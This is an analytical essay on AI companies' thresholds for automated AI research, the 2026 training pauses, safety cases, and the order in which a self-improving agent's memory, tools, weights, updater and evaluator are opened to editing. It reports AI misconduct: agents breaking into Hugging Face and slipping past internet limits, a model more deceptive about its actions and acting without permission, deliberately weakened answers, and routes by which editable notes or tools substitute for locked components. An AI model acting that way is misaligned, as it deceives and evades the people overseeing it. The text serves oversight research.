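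Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic labels this level of automation AL4, meaning that Claude takes the lead and people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure partly depends on how accurately those models rate work done by Claude.

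The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's claim is hard to compare with Anthropic's, because Anthropic measured a share of its work while OpenAI described a level of ability.

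Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced an OpenAI chart of how much its median researcher spends on coding agents. The figure rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. He also transcribed a video that Anthropic made for investors before its stock market listing. In it, Anthropic says its model Mythos got Claude running on a new make of chip in three days with almost no human help, whereas such work used to take dozens of engineers months. The company also expects Claude to discover *compute multipliers* by itself. A fourfold multiplier lets it train an equally good model with a quarter of the computing power. Anthropic had a reason to make such gains sound large, because it was preparing to sell shares.

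Outsiders have little to check these figures against. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, and that it is unclear how much AI speeds up the research. Companies do not systematically report how much of the work AI does, how much computing power its experiments use, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. This gap matters because the companies' main thresholds depend on how much AI speeds up AI research.

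### Thresholds for automated research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches *High* if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches *Critical* if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time for a generation of model improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

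The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework doesn't define "superhuman research scientist". Models already beat people at some narrow tasks, so OpenAI needs a criterion that separates those tasks from research as a whole. The speed condition is clearer, but it gives a late warning. By the time OpenAI could confirm that progress had continued at five times the 2024 pace for three months, it would have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace.

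Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets one threshold for automated research. Anthropic's models reach it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if AI capabilities advance at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic compares the new rate with the one it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.

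Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' progress into one. If *G* is the factor by which progress multiplies effective computing power in a normal year, the doubled rate is

$$G_{\text{doubled}}=G^2$$

In Anthropic's example, three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient give a *G* of 9, so the threshold is roughly 81. This threshold is much harder to reach than a doubling of researchers' productivity, since twice as much research does not necessarily bring twice as much progress. Anthropic may act when it expects a doubling, without waiting to observe one. If it waited for six months of data, effective computing power would already have grown ninefold, as much as in a normal year.

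Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made research three times as fast while harder problems and a shortage of chips made it three times as slow, because progress would continue at its old rate. The rule measures acceleration, not how much the company depends on its models. Claude could therefore do most of the research, including the tests of its successor, without reaching the threshold.

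A separate threshold in the policy covers part of this gap. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies, where models could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

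Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, which the company has since revised, also had two levels for machine-learning research. One was a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. The other was the ability to fully automate the work of a Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a cost comparable to the team's.

Companies already find it difficult to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier, lower threshold for the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The current policy has no separate threshold for entry-level research, though Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds.

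### What must exist before work continues

At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI's framework requires stronger security. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified these safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the April 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified them. The length of a halt would therefore depend on how quickly OpenAI did so and how demanding it chose to make them.

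In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI said the decision to pursue it should also depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choice.

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans for the automated research threshold include unusually ambitious security projects and complete logs of all critical AI development work. AI would search those logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The company would also examine Claude's behaviour, partly with interpretability tools, and publish a *Risk Report*.

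The recommendation for the industry is stricter, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it if its rivals don't. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody who uses or steals the model, even with a government's support, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious employees, up to the chief executive, and the models themselves. Anthropic warns that models may by then do much of the research behind the risk assessment, so reviewers should consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence, just as a system might alter an evaluator it can edit, but at the scale of a company.

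Security is a concern well before this threshold. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents already have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took over one could subtly influence the development of later models. As with subliminal learning, the damage might not be visible in the training data.

Some rules require developers to disclose information but do not stop the work. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the next one must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose research or misalignment risks well above those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

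### Who decides, and what the exceptions are

At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to leadership, and a board committee oversees the process. At Google, several internal councils may review and approve the response once a model reaches a warning level, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models impose much of the risk anyway.

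Outside checks are weaker. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if a model has crossed the research threshold and its public version leaves out important information. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. But the policy allows them 30 days after the report goes to the board and gives them no power to block a decision.

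Competition can loosen the requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it keeps a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own fall short of theirs.

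This leaves out what may be the most likely situation, a rival close behind with weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it can still choose to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, giving his personal view, that he expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

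The disagreement is partly about whether other companies would also pause if one did. If none would, the company that pauses loses influence and the risk from its rivals remains. But if others would follow, a company that uses the exception gives up a chance to slow everyone down. Two companies that doubt each other's safeguards could both go ahead even if each would prefer that both wait. A shared standard would reduce this problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

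### Limits on helping others build models

In June 2026, according to release documents quoted by Willison, Anthropic tried another way of slowing AI research, by making Claude Fable 5 less effective at frontier language-model development, such as building systems for the first stage of training or designing specialised chips. Its methods included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's activations and applying small corrections to its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

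Anthropic would not tell users when a limit applied, although it made its interventions visible for cyber and biology restrictions. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. Hidden limits could also mislead outside researchers who test the model's ability to do AI research, because they might mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. Willison later noted that Anthropic had walked back the policy after widespread anger among researchers.

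Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, criticised the concentration of power, because Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while making it less useful to everyone else, which might widen its lead. He suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should instead give everyone else access and not use it for frontier research itself. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement, but he said a company that sincerely wanted to would do this.

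His proposal addresses the imbalance better than the speed. The frontier could still advance, despite his claim that "by definition" it would not, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one. That rival would then have to stop using its new model, and another company could overtake it in turn, so progress would continue as the lead changed hands. Anthropic's limits might have slowed other companies, but they did not slow Anthropic.

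### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case*, an idea from safety-critical industries, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the coding agent, one claim might be that it cannot reach the internet during training. The company would support this claim with its network settings and the results of attempted escapes. It would also state its assumptions, such as that the sandbox has no serious unknown flaw. If someone found such a flaw, the claim would lose its support even if the agent had never used the flaw.

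In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is harder to anticipate than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three technical parts:

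- *Alignment training.* The developer finds and repairs training tasks that reward cheating. It also tracks whether the model behaves differently because it recognises a test, and, as The Indian Express adds, sets a level at which this blocks the run.
- *Containment.* The developer isolates the model in several layers and keeps attacking those layers to find weaknesses. It stores records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.
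- *Monitoring.* The developer sets a deadline for answering high-priority alerts. If nobody acknowledges one in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

Before a run, another team member writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. This is a form of separation of duties, but every reviewer with a veto works for the company that wants the model. Auditors and the board's safety committee would have enough access to check the safety case. The leader responsible for the run would also answer for it in performance reviews.

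If a new problem undermines the case, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* mentions another requirement, that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including data it generated and work it graded. Without such a record, the model's mistakes could persist after it is withdrawn, as faults can persist after a rollback.

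The guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training. They don't cover a model that writes training code for OpenAI's researchers, because that is internal deployment, even though this use may affect every later training run. Other rules cover some of this gap. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment. Its legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

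### The pauses of 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that the early company policies included conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI stopped training more than once in 2026, but more because of incidents and its leaders' judgement than because of any threshold for self-improvement.

OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cyber risk when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. After the break-in, outsiders debated which level applied. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

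OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It cited the break-in and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber risk. It extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools, and concluded that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and described how the company strengthened the safeguards for its release instead of stopping the model permanently.

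OpenAI paused training again later in September, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models whose training it had paused. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and carried out tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is a useful precedent because OpenAI rejected the model for its behaviour, regardless of its capability.

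OpenAI seems to have resumed training in the autumn. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, has a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences, and by December the company was writing about the pause in the past tense. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic described this decision as independent of any safety incidents.

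These episodes show that companies will accept some delay and expense. They are weaker evidence about the self-improvement thresholds, because none of the pauses depended on a finding that a model had sped up AI research too much.

### Rules for components and rules for capability levels

In December 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. For a text of *N* tokens,

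$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also would not capture gains from rewriting the scaffold, which can leave the weights unchanged, so the other evaluations would have to detect them.

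Rules that restrict a particular component do not depend on such a measurement. The table separates them from rules that apply at a given level of capability or risk.

| Rule | What it restricts | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no live internet access | The model's network permissions | All frontier training |
| OpenAI: graders cannot read the model's reasoning | What the evaluator sees | Frontier reinforcement learning, under the proposed guidelines |
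| OpenAI: unalterable records of agents' actions | Logs | Training, evaluation and internal deployment, under the proposed guidelines |
| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | Further development as a whole | When a model reaches the level |
| Anthropic: automated research | No particular component; calls for security, logs and a risk assessment | When models could replace its researchers or have doubled the rate of progress |
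| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Possibly access to code and other assets | When people rely heavily on a model that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage |

Rules about specific components can be in place before anyone knows how capable a model is, but the current ones cover only part of what a model could change. OpenAI's rules protect the network, the logs and one input to the graders. Anthropic recommends restricting access and reviewing code, but its policy doesn't list any graders, tests or training programs that Claude may not edit. Under that policy, Claude could write the program that grades its successor, as long as the people responsible accepted the overall risk assessment.

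A safety case could be more specific by naming every program that affects a training run's rewards, the people and models that can edit each one, and the person who approved the version in use. Whoever writes the dissent report could then check this list against the access records, which is easier than judging whether a model has become a superhuman research scientist.

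## In what order components should be opened to editing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies do not give an order for opening components to editing, for example an agent's notes before its tools, or its weights before its updater. Researchers have proposed several orders, mostly without experiments. They disagree most about the updater, which one design makes largely editable from the start and another opens last.

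### Fixed parts and changeable parts

*GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) describes a design meant to preserve a system's original goals while its intelligence improves radically. Goertzel argued for the design informally and did not prove that it works. His blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) seems to describe a forerunner. Its title comes from a friend's joke that a self-modifying system needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch from outside and keep reminding it of its goals.

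| Part | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal evaluator | Rates how well each possible future meets the goal | No |
| Tester | Checks how well a predictor would have done on past data | No |
| Metaprogram | Directs the search for better parts and divides resources among them | No |
| Operating program | Chooses the system's actions | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates what a new operating program would lead to | Yes |
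| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |

In the coding agent, the searcher corresponds to the part of the updater that writes proposals. Goertzel's split would therefore open that part at the same time as the tools and prompts. The predictor is a weak point because it helps decide which operating program to install and the system can replace it. The tester checks a new predictor only against past data. A predictor that was right about 500 earlier edits to tools could pass and still be wrong about the first edit that affects permissions.

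Goertzel conjectured that such a system would keep its structure if preserving the structure were part of its goal, the goal evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He thought it would be harder to build a goal evaluator that adapts as the world changes but keeps to the spirit of the original goals. If a second system of the same design supplied the evaluator, that system would need its own evaluator, so the chain has to end in something else, such as people or fixed code. His later work, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), also considers goals that change in a controlled way.

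*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) sets a similar limit on a system that starts from a small amount of code and adds and deletes its own components as it runs. The system may never rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because doing so might let it break its designers' constraints. A prototype learned to hold real-time conversations with people by observing them.

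### Small edits and many levels

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), by Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, objects that most research asks whether an agent can prove a proposed edit beneficial, but leaves out how the agent comes up with edits and how to build an agent able to judge them. In their alternative, *experience-based AI*, the agent grows through small edits that it tests continually.

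For the coding agent, this suggests limiting the size of each edit before deciding which components to open to editing. Small edits are easier to read and their effects are easier to trace, but an edit's size is a poor predictor of the harm it can do. In the experiment by Roesner and Kohno, a single added instruction to skip certificate checks made later versions of Hyperagents write insecure code.

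*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) divides self-improvement into four levels: hardware, learning, code and goals. The paper describes how an AI might improve and does not offer the levels as a schedule for granting permissions. But the levels include changes that a list of editable files would miss. For example, the coding agent can do more by renting more computers, without editing anything, so the company also has to limit the agent's budget.

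Turchin expects diminishing returns at each level, but gains at different levels may multiply. If each of his roughly 30 sublevels improved performance by 10 percent, performance would rise about 17-fold (1.1³⁰). A company that approved each step because it added little could therefore miss a large overall gain.

He also warns that testing becomes much harder as a system grows more complex. If the agent makes ten edits each to its notes, tools and prompts, and the company can switch each edit on or off, the edits to one component can combine in 1,024 ways, and all 30 can combine in about a billion. The company needs to test only the combination it runs, but if that combination fails, there are far more possible causes to investigate. This is a practical reason to open one component at a time.

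### A ranking by risk

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) gives the most detailed order. It describes a network of personal assistants that improve under their owner's control. The table combines Yang's risk ratings with an eight-stage plan for building the system.

| What changes | Risk rating | Stage that opens it |
|---|---|---|
| The current answer | Low | 1 |
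| Memory | Low to moderate | 5 |
| Skills and tools | Moderate | 5 and 6 |
| Prompts, routing and planning | Moderate to high | 6 |
| Weights | High | 8 |
| Updater | High to very high | 8 |

Stages 2 to 4 mostly build what the later edits need, including tests whose answers the agent cannot see. Stage 6 adds quarantine for proposed changes, gradual release and rollback. Stage 8 begins only after all these controls work reliably. The agent cannot change the permissions, the criteria for judging changes, the audit logs or the shutdown controls at any stage.

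The plan does not follow the ratings exactly. Yang rates the updater as riskier than the weights but opens both in the last stage. The ratings are also untested, because Yang reports no implementation and presents the work as a proposal.

Research has developed in a broadly similar order. Niu and colleagues describe a progression from improving products under a fixed procedure to modifying the agent to improving the procedure itself. But researchers may have started with what was easiest to build, so this history is not evidence that the order is safe.

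### Four criteria and where they disagree

The proposals rely on four considerations: whether people can read an edit, whether they can undo it, how much else depends on it, and whether it affects how the system judges later edits. The table applies them to the coding agent.

| Component | Can people read the edit? | Can they undo it? | What depends on it? | Does it affect later judging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
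| Memory | Yes | Yes, if records show where the note spread | Every task that loads the note | If the evaluator reads the notes |
| Skills and tools | Mostly, but code can hide faults | Yes, except for what the tool has already done | Tasks that use the tool | If the evaluator shares the code |
| Prompts and workflow | Yes, but the effect is hard to predict | Yes, from a saved copy | Nearly every task | If the evaluator shares them |
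| Weights | No | Only by undoing a whole training round | Everything the model does | If the same model acts as judge |
| Updater | Yes | Yes, but its earlier edits remain | Every later proposal | Indirectly |
| Evaluator | Yes | Yes, but the versions it accepted remain | Every later selection | Directly |

One reason for the company to open the evaluator before the weights is that people can more easily read and undo edits to it. An engineer can read a change to the scoring code in minutes and restore the old file just as quickly. But a change to the evaluator also affects how it judges later edits, which is a reason to open the weights first.

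Memory creates a similar conflict. The number of tasks that a faulty edit affects is roughly

$$E=n\,s\,d$$

where *n* is the number of tasks per day, *s* is the share that use the edit, and *d* is the number of days before someone finds the fault. At 40 tasks a day, a bad note that the agent loads every time affects 560 tasks in two weeks. A bad tool that it uses in 5 percent of tasks affects 28. The note is easier to read than the tool, but it affects 20 times as many tasks.

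Adding up ratings for the four criteria would hide these conflicts. An evaluator might score well overall because its code is readable and easy to restore, but neither quality makes up for the effect that editing it has on how later changes are judged. The company could instead set a separate condition for each criterion and open a component to editing only when it meets all of them.

The company could also open only part of a component. For example, it could open project notes to editing first and general notes later, because a note loaded in only one project has a much smaller reach than a general one. A ranking that treats all memory alike would leave out this option.

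### Measurements of safety loss

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests how safety changes when agents modify their weights, memory, tools or workflow. It uses *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour. The results give little support for treating memory as a minor risk.

In the main memory experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts, while its weights stayed the same. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without the saved strategies in its input. In the workflow experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds improving how an agent organised its coding work. The resulting workflow made three independent attempts and combined them. Both experiments used the same benchmark of harmful coding requests.

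| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals after a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Memory reduced the refusal rate by more percentage points (45 compared with 31), but the new workflow eliminated a larger share of the original refusals (85 percent compared with 45). The success rate of harmful requests rose by 20 percentage points with memory and by 29 with the new workflow. The experiments also used different base models, one of which refused far more often to begin with. The results therefore show that both kinds of edit can be dangerous, but not which is worse.

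The workflow's combining step tended to select the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the more harmful one. An engineer could read the whole workflow and see only an ordinary way to improve code, so readability is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

The fix for memory was an instruction to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently, and the fix for the workflow was an instruction to consider safety when combining answers. Neither restored the original refusal rate. Removing the stored strategies would return the coding agent to its earlier state, but any useful lessons they contained would also be lost.

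Memory can also lead an agent to repeat a past success in a situation where it doesn't fit. Shao and colleagues gave seven models histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 percent of 40 test cases, leading models chose actions that had worked before but now harmed the user or the business. One medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the histories, no model made an unsafe choice. The researchers wrote the histories by hand for this test, so the 60 percent figure does not measure how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

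In the tool experiment, each agent first did a harmless task in which it might write a tool, then a similar task with a security risk. Averaged over eight models, 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely. The tool was faulty in 34.5 percent of all second tasks, and in another 31 percent the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, for example without a necessary check. A company that inspects tools only when the agent creates them would miss nearly half of these failures. The experiment did not test agents that were unable to keep tools, so it does not show how much of the risk comes from keeping them.

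Agents did much worse with tools made from outside code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3 percent of the time. When told to check for safety first, it refused 69 percent of the time. Tools therefore shouldn't all have the same place in the order. The company might let the agent write small tools long before letting it install programs from the internet.

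Every model that trained on its own data also became less safe, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. A computer-use agent that had refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites no longer did either. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

The timing of the decline differed too. One group of models became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent with memory behaved steadily, then became much less safe by round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it seems to have learned that refunds bring good ratings.

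These patterns call for different tests. A rule that allows each training round to lower safety by one point could permit a 20-point fall over 20 rounds, so the company should compare each new model with the original as well as with its predecessor. For memory, a test every 50 rounds might come too late, so the company could also test whenever an unusual action earns a high rating, before the agent turns the case into a general note.

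### How to test a ranking

A fair ranking would require the same agent, tasks and safety tests for every component. Gong and colleagues propose comparing a system that keeps changing with a copy in which one kind of update is frozen. If *g* measures risk and *Z* is the state of the system and its surroundings after a set period, the effect of allowing that update is

$$\Gamma=\mathbb{E}\left[g(Z^{\text{evolving}})-g(Z^{\text{frozen}})\right]$$

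For example, the company could run two copies of the coding agent for 50 rounds, freezing the memory of one. If the copy with editable memory then skips permission checks in 12 percent of test tasks and the copy with frozen memory does so in 4 percent, editable memory has added 8 percentage points of risk under those conditions. By repeating the test for tools, prompts and weights, the company could order the components by measured risk for that agent.

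Reporting how much editing each component improved the agent's work would also help. An edit that adds 8 points of risk but brings a large gain may deserve more safety work than one that adds 4 points and brings no gain. Components can also interact. Memory and tools might each be safe to edit alone but unsafe together, for example if the agent saves a note to use a tool in the wrong situation. Testing every combination of four components would require 16 versions of the experiment.

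### Should systems improve safety tools first?

Another proposal orders edits by their purpose. The company would let the agent improve tests, monitors and inspection tools before its own general abilities. Better tools could make every later step safer, and the company could check much of this work by planting faults and counting how many a new tool finds.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated alignment researchers, AI systems that work on making other models behave as intended, had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This is encouraging, but a system that succeeds only 74 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of ten successes in a row. The ten failures may also not represent those a company will face later. A comparison with human researchers would be informative only if both groups had the same time, tools and information.

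The main objection to opening safety tools first is that it means trusting the system with its own oversight. Gong and colleagues note that automated alignment research can involve changing the procedures that govern later updates. Opening safety tools first could therefore mean opening the updater or evaluator first, which is the opposite of Yang's order.

The conflict is smaller if the agent can write new safety tools but cannot replace old ones with them. Suppose the current monitor catches 60 percent of edits that skip permission checks, and the agent proposes a monitor that finds more planted faults overall but misses all of these edits. Replacing the old monitor would let them all through, but if the company ran both monitors and investigated alarms from either, it would still catch 60 percent.

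This protection can increase the number of false alarms. If the old monitor flags 20 of every 1,000 harmless edits and the new one flags 50, people may have to review up to 70 false alarms. After the company adds several monitors this way, reviewers might start to ignore the alarms. The company would eventually need to retire some monitors, and people outside the loop should make that decision. A new monitor also needs read-only access to the logs, so that a fault in the monitor can't damage the evidence.

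Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that people and AI improve together, with AI systems working with human researchers instead of replacing them. If people take part in each step, they may be better able to judge the next one. But taking part does not guarantee this, because they may come to rely on the AI's conclusions.

Yang suggests detecting such reliance by testing people without the AI as well as with it. Suppose an engineer working alone finds six of ten planted faults. After a year with an AI assistant, the engineer finds nine with its help but only four alone. The team's results have improved, but the engineer has become less able to check the assistant. Yang proposes comparing people who work without AI, delegate tasks to it, work alongside it or use it as a tutor. The prediction that tutoring would leave people more capable than delegation is still untested.

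### Early limits can entrench mistakes

A commenter on *Chinese Parent Theorem* argued that any system with inflexible goals will eventually fail in a changing world. Goertzel partly agreed but replied that a strategy can still be useful for a limited time. A better answer is that people can still edit a part that the system cannot. The design by Nivel and colleagues lacks this safeguard. It is meant to run for long periods without its designers, and outsiders can give it only indirect instructions, which the system itself evaluates. A mistake in its fixed motivations could therefore be very hard to correct.

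The order of opening can also preserve a mistake in the parts that the system may edit. Suppose the agent's prompt is poor, and the company opens only its memory. Over several months, the agent writes notes that work around the prompt. When the company later opens the prompt as well, the test scores look like this:

| | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 50% | 60% |
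| New prompt | 65% | 55% |

Changing only the prompt or removing only the notes lowers the current score of 60 percent, so the agent is stuck in the kind of dead end that an archive helps to avoid. When the company opens a new component to editing, it should therefore also try edits to that component on a version of the agent from before it adapted to the limit.

### Competitors may skip steps

A rival that opens every component to editing at once might progress faster. If the company responds by dropping its own safeguards, the order will fail when it matters most.

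But skipping a step does not always bring an advantage. In the Hyperagents experiments, making the updater editable gave no clear benefit on coding tasks, and letting the system choose which earlier versions to modify did no better than a simple fixed rule. The company could measure the gain from making a component editable in an isolated copy of the system before deciding whether the delay would put it at a disadvantage. It could also put the most effort into safeguards for the components with large gains, so that those components are ready to open sooner.

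This does not answer the objection when a dangerous edit brings a large and lasting lead. In that case, as with pauses in training, the company would need a standard that its rivals also follow and a way to detect violations.

### Permitted parts can do the work of forbidden ones

The last objection is that editing an open component can have the same effect as editing a locked one. If the company locks the updater but leaves memory open, the agent can save a note such as "when a repair fails, propose a change to the search tool first". If the updater reads this note, the note changes how the agent improves itself. A tool that sends difficult questions to a stronger model can do the work of a new base model, even though the company has locked the weights.

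Yang's definition of recursive improvement partly covers this problem, because it includes accepted changes that alter only the range of changes the procedure can effectively search. The note about failed repairs therefore belongs with edits to the updater.

The company can test whether the agent's notes influence the updater by running the same updater on 50 recorded failures, once with the notes and once without, and repeating each run to account for chance. If the proposals differ consistently, the notes are influencing the updater and need the same level of approval. The company could instead withhold the notes from the updater, although it may then propose worse edits. A network rule outside the agent's control would block the tool that calls another model from connecting to it, regardless of the tool's code.

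These checks work only for substitutes that somebody has thought of. A more capable agent may find others, so opening even a low-risk component can give the agent more influence over closed components than the company intended. The company should therefore repeat the tests on the whole system each time it opens a component or installs a stronger base model.
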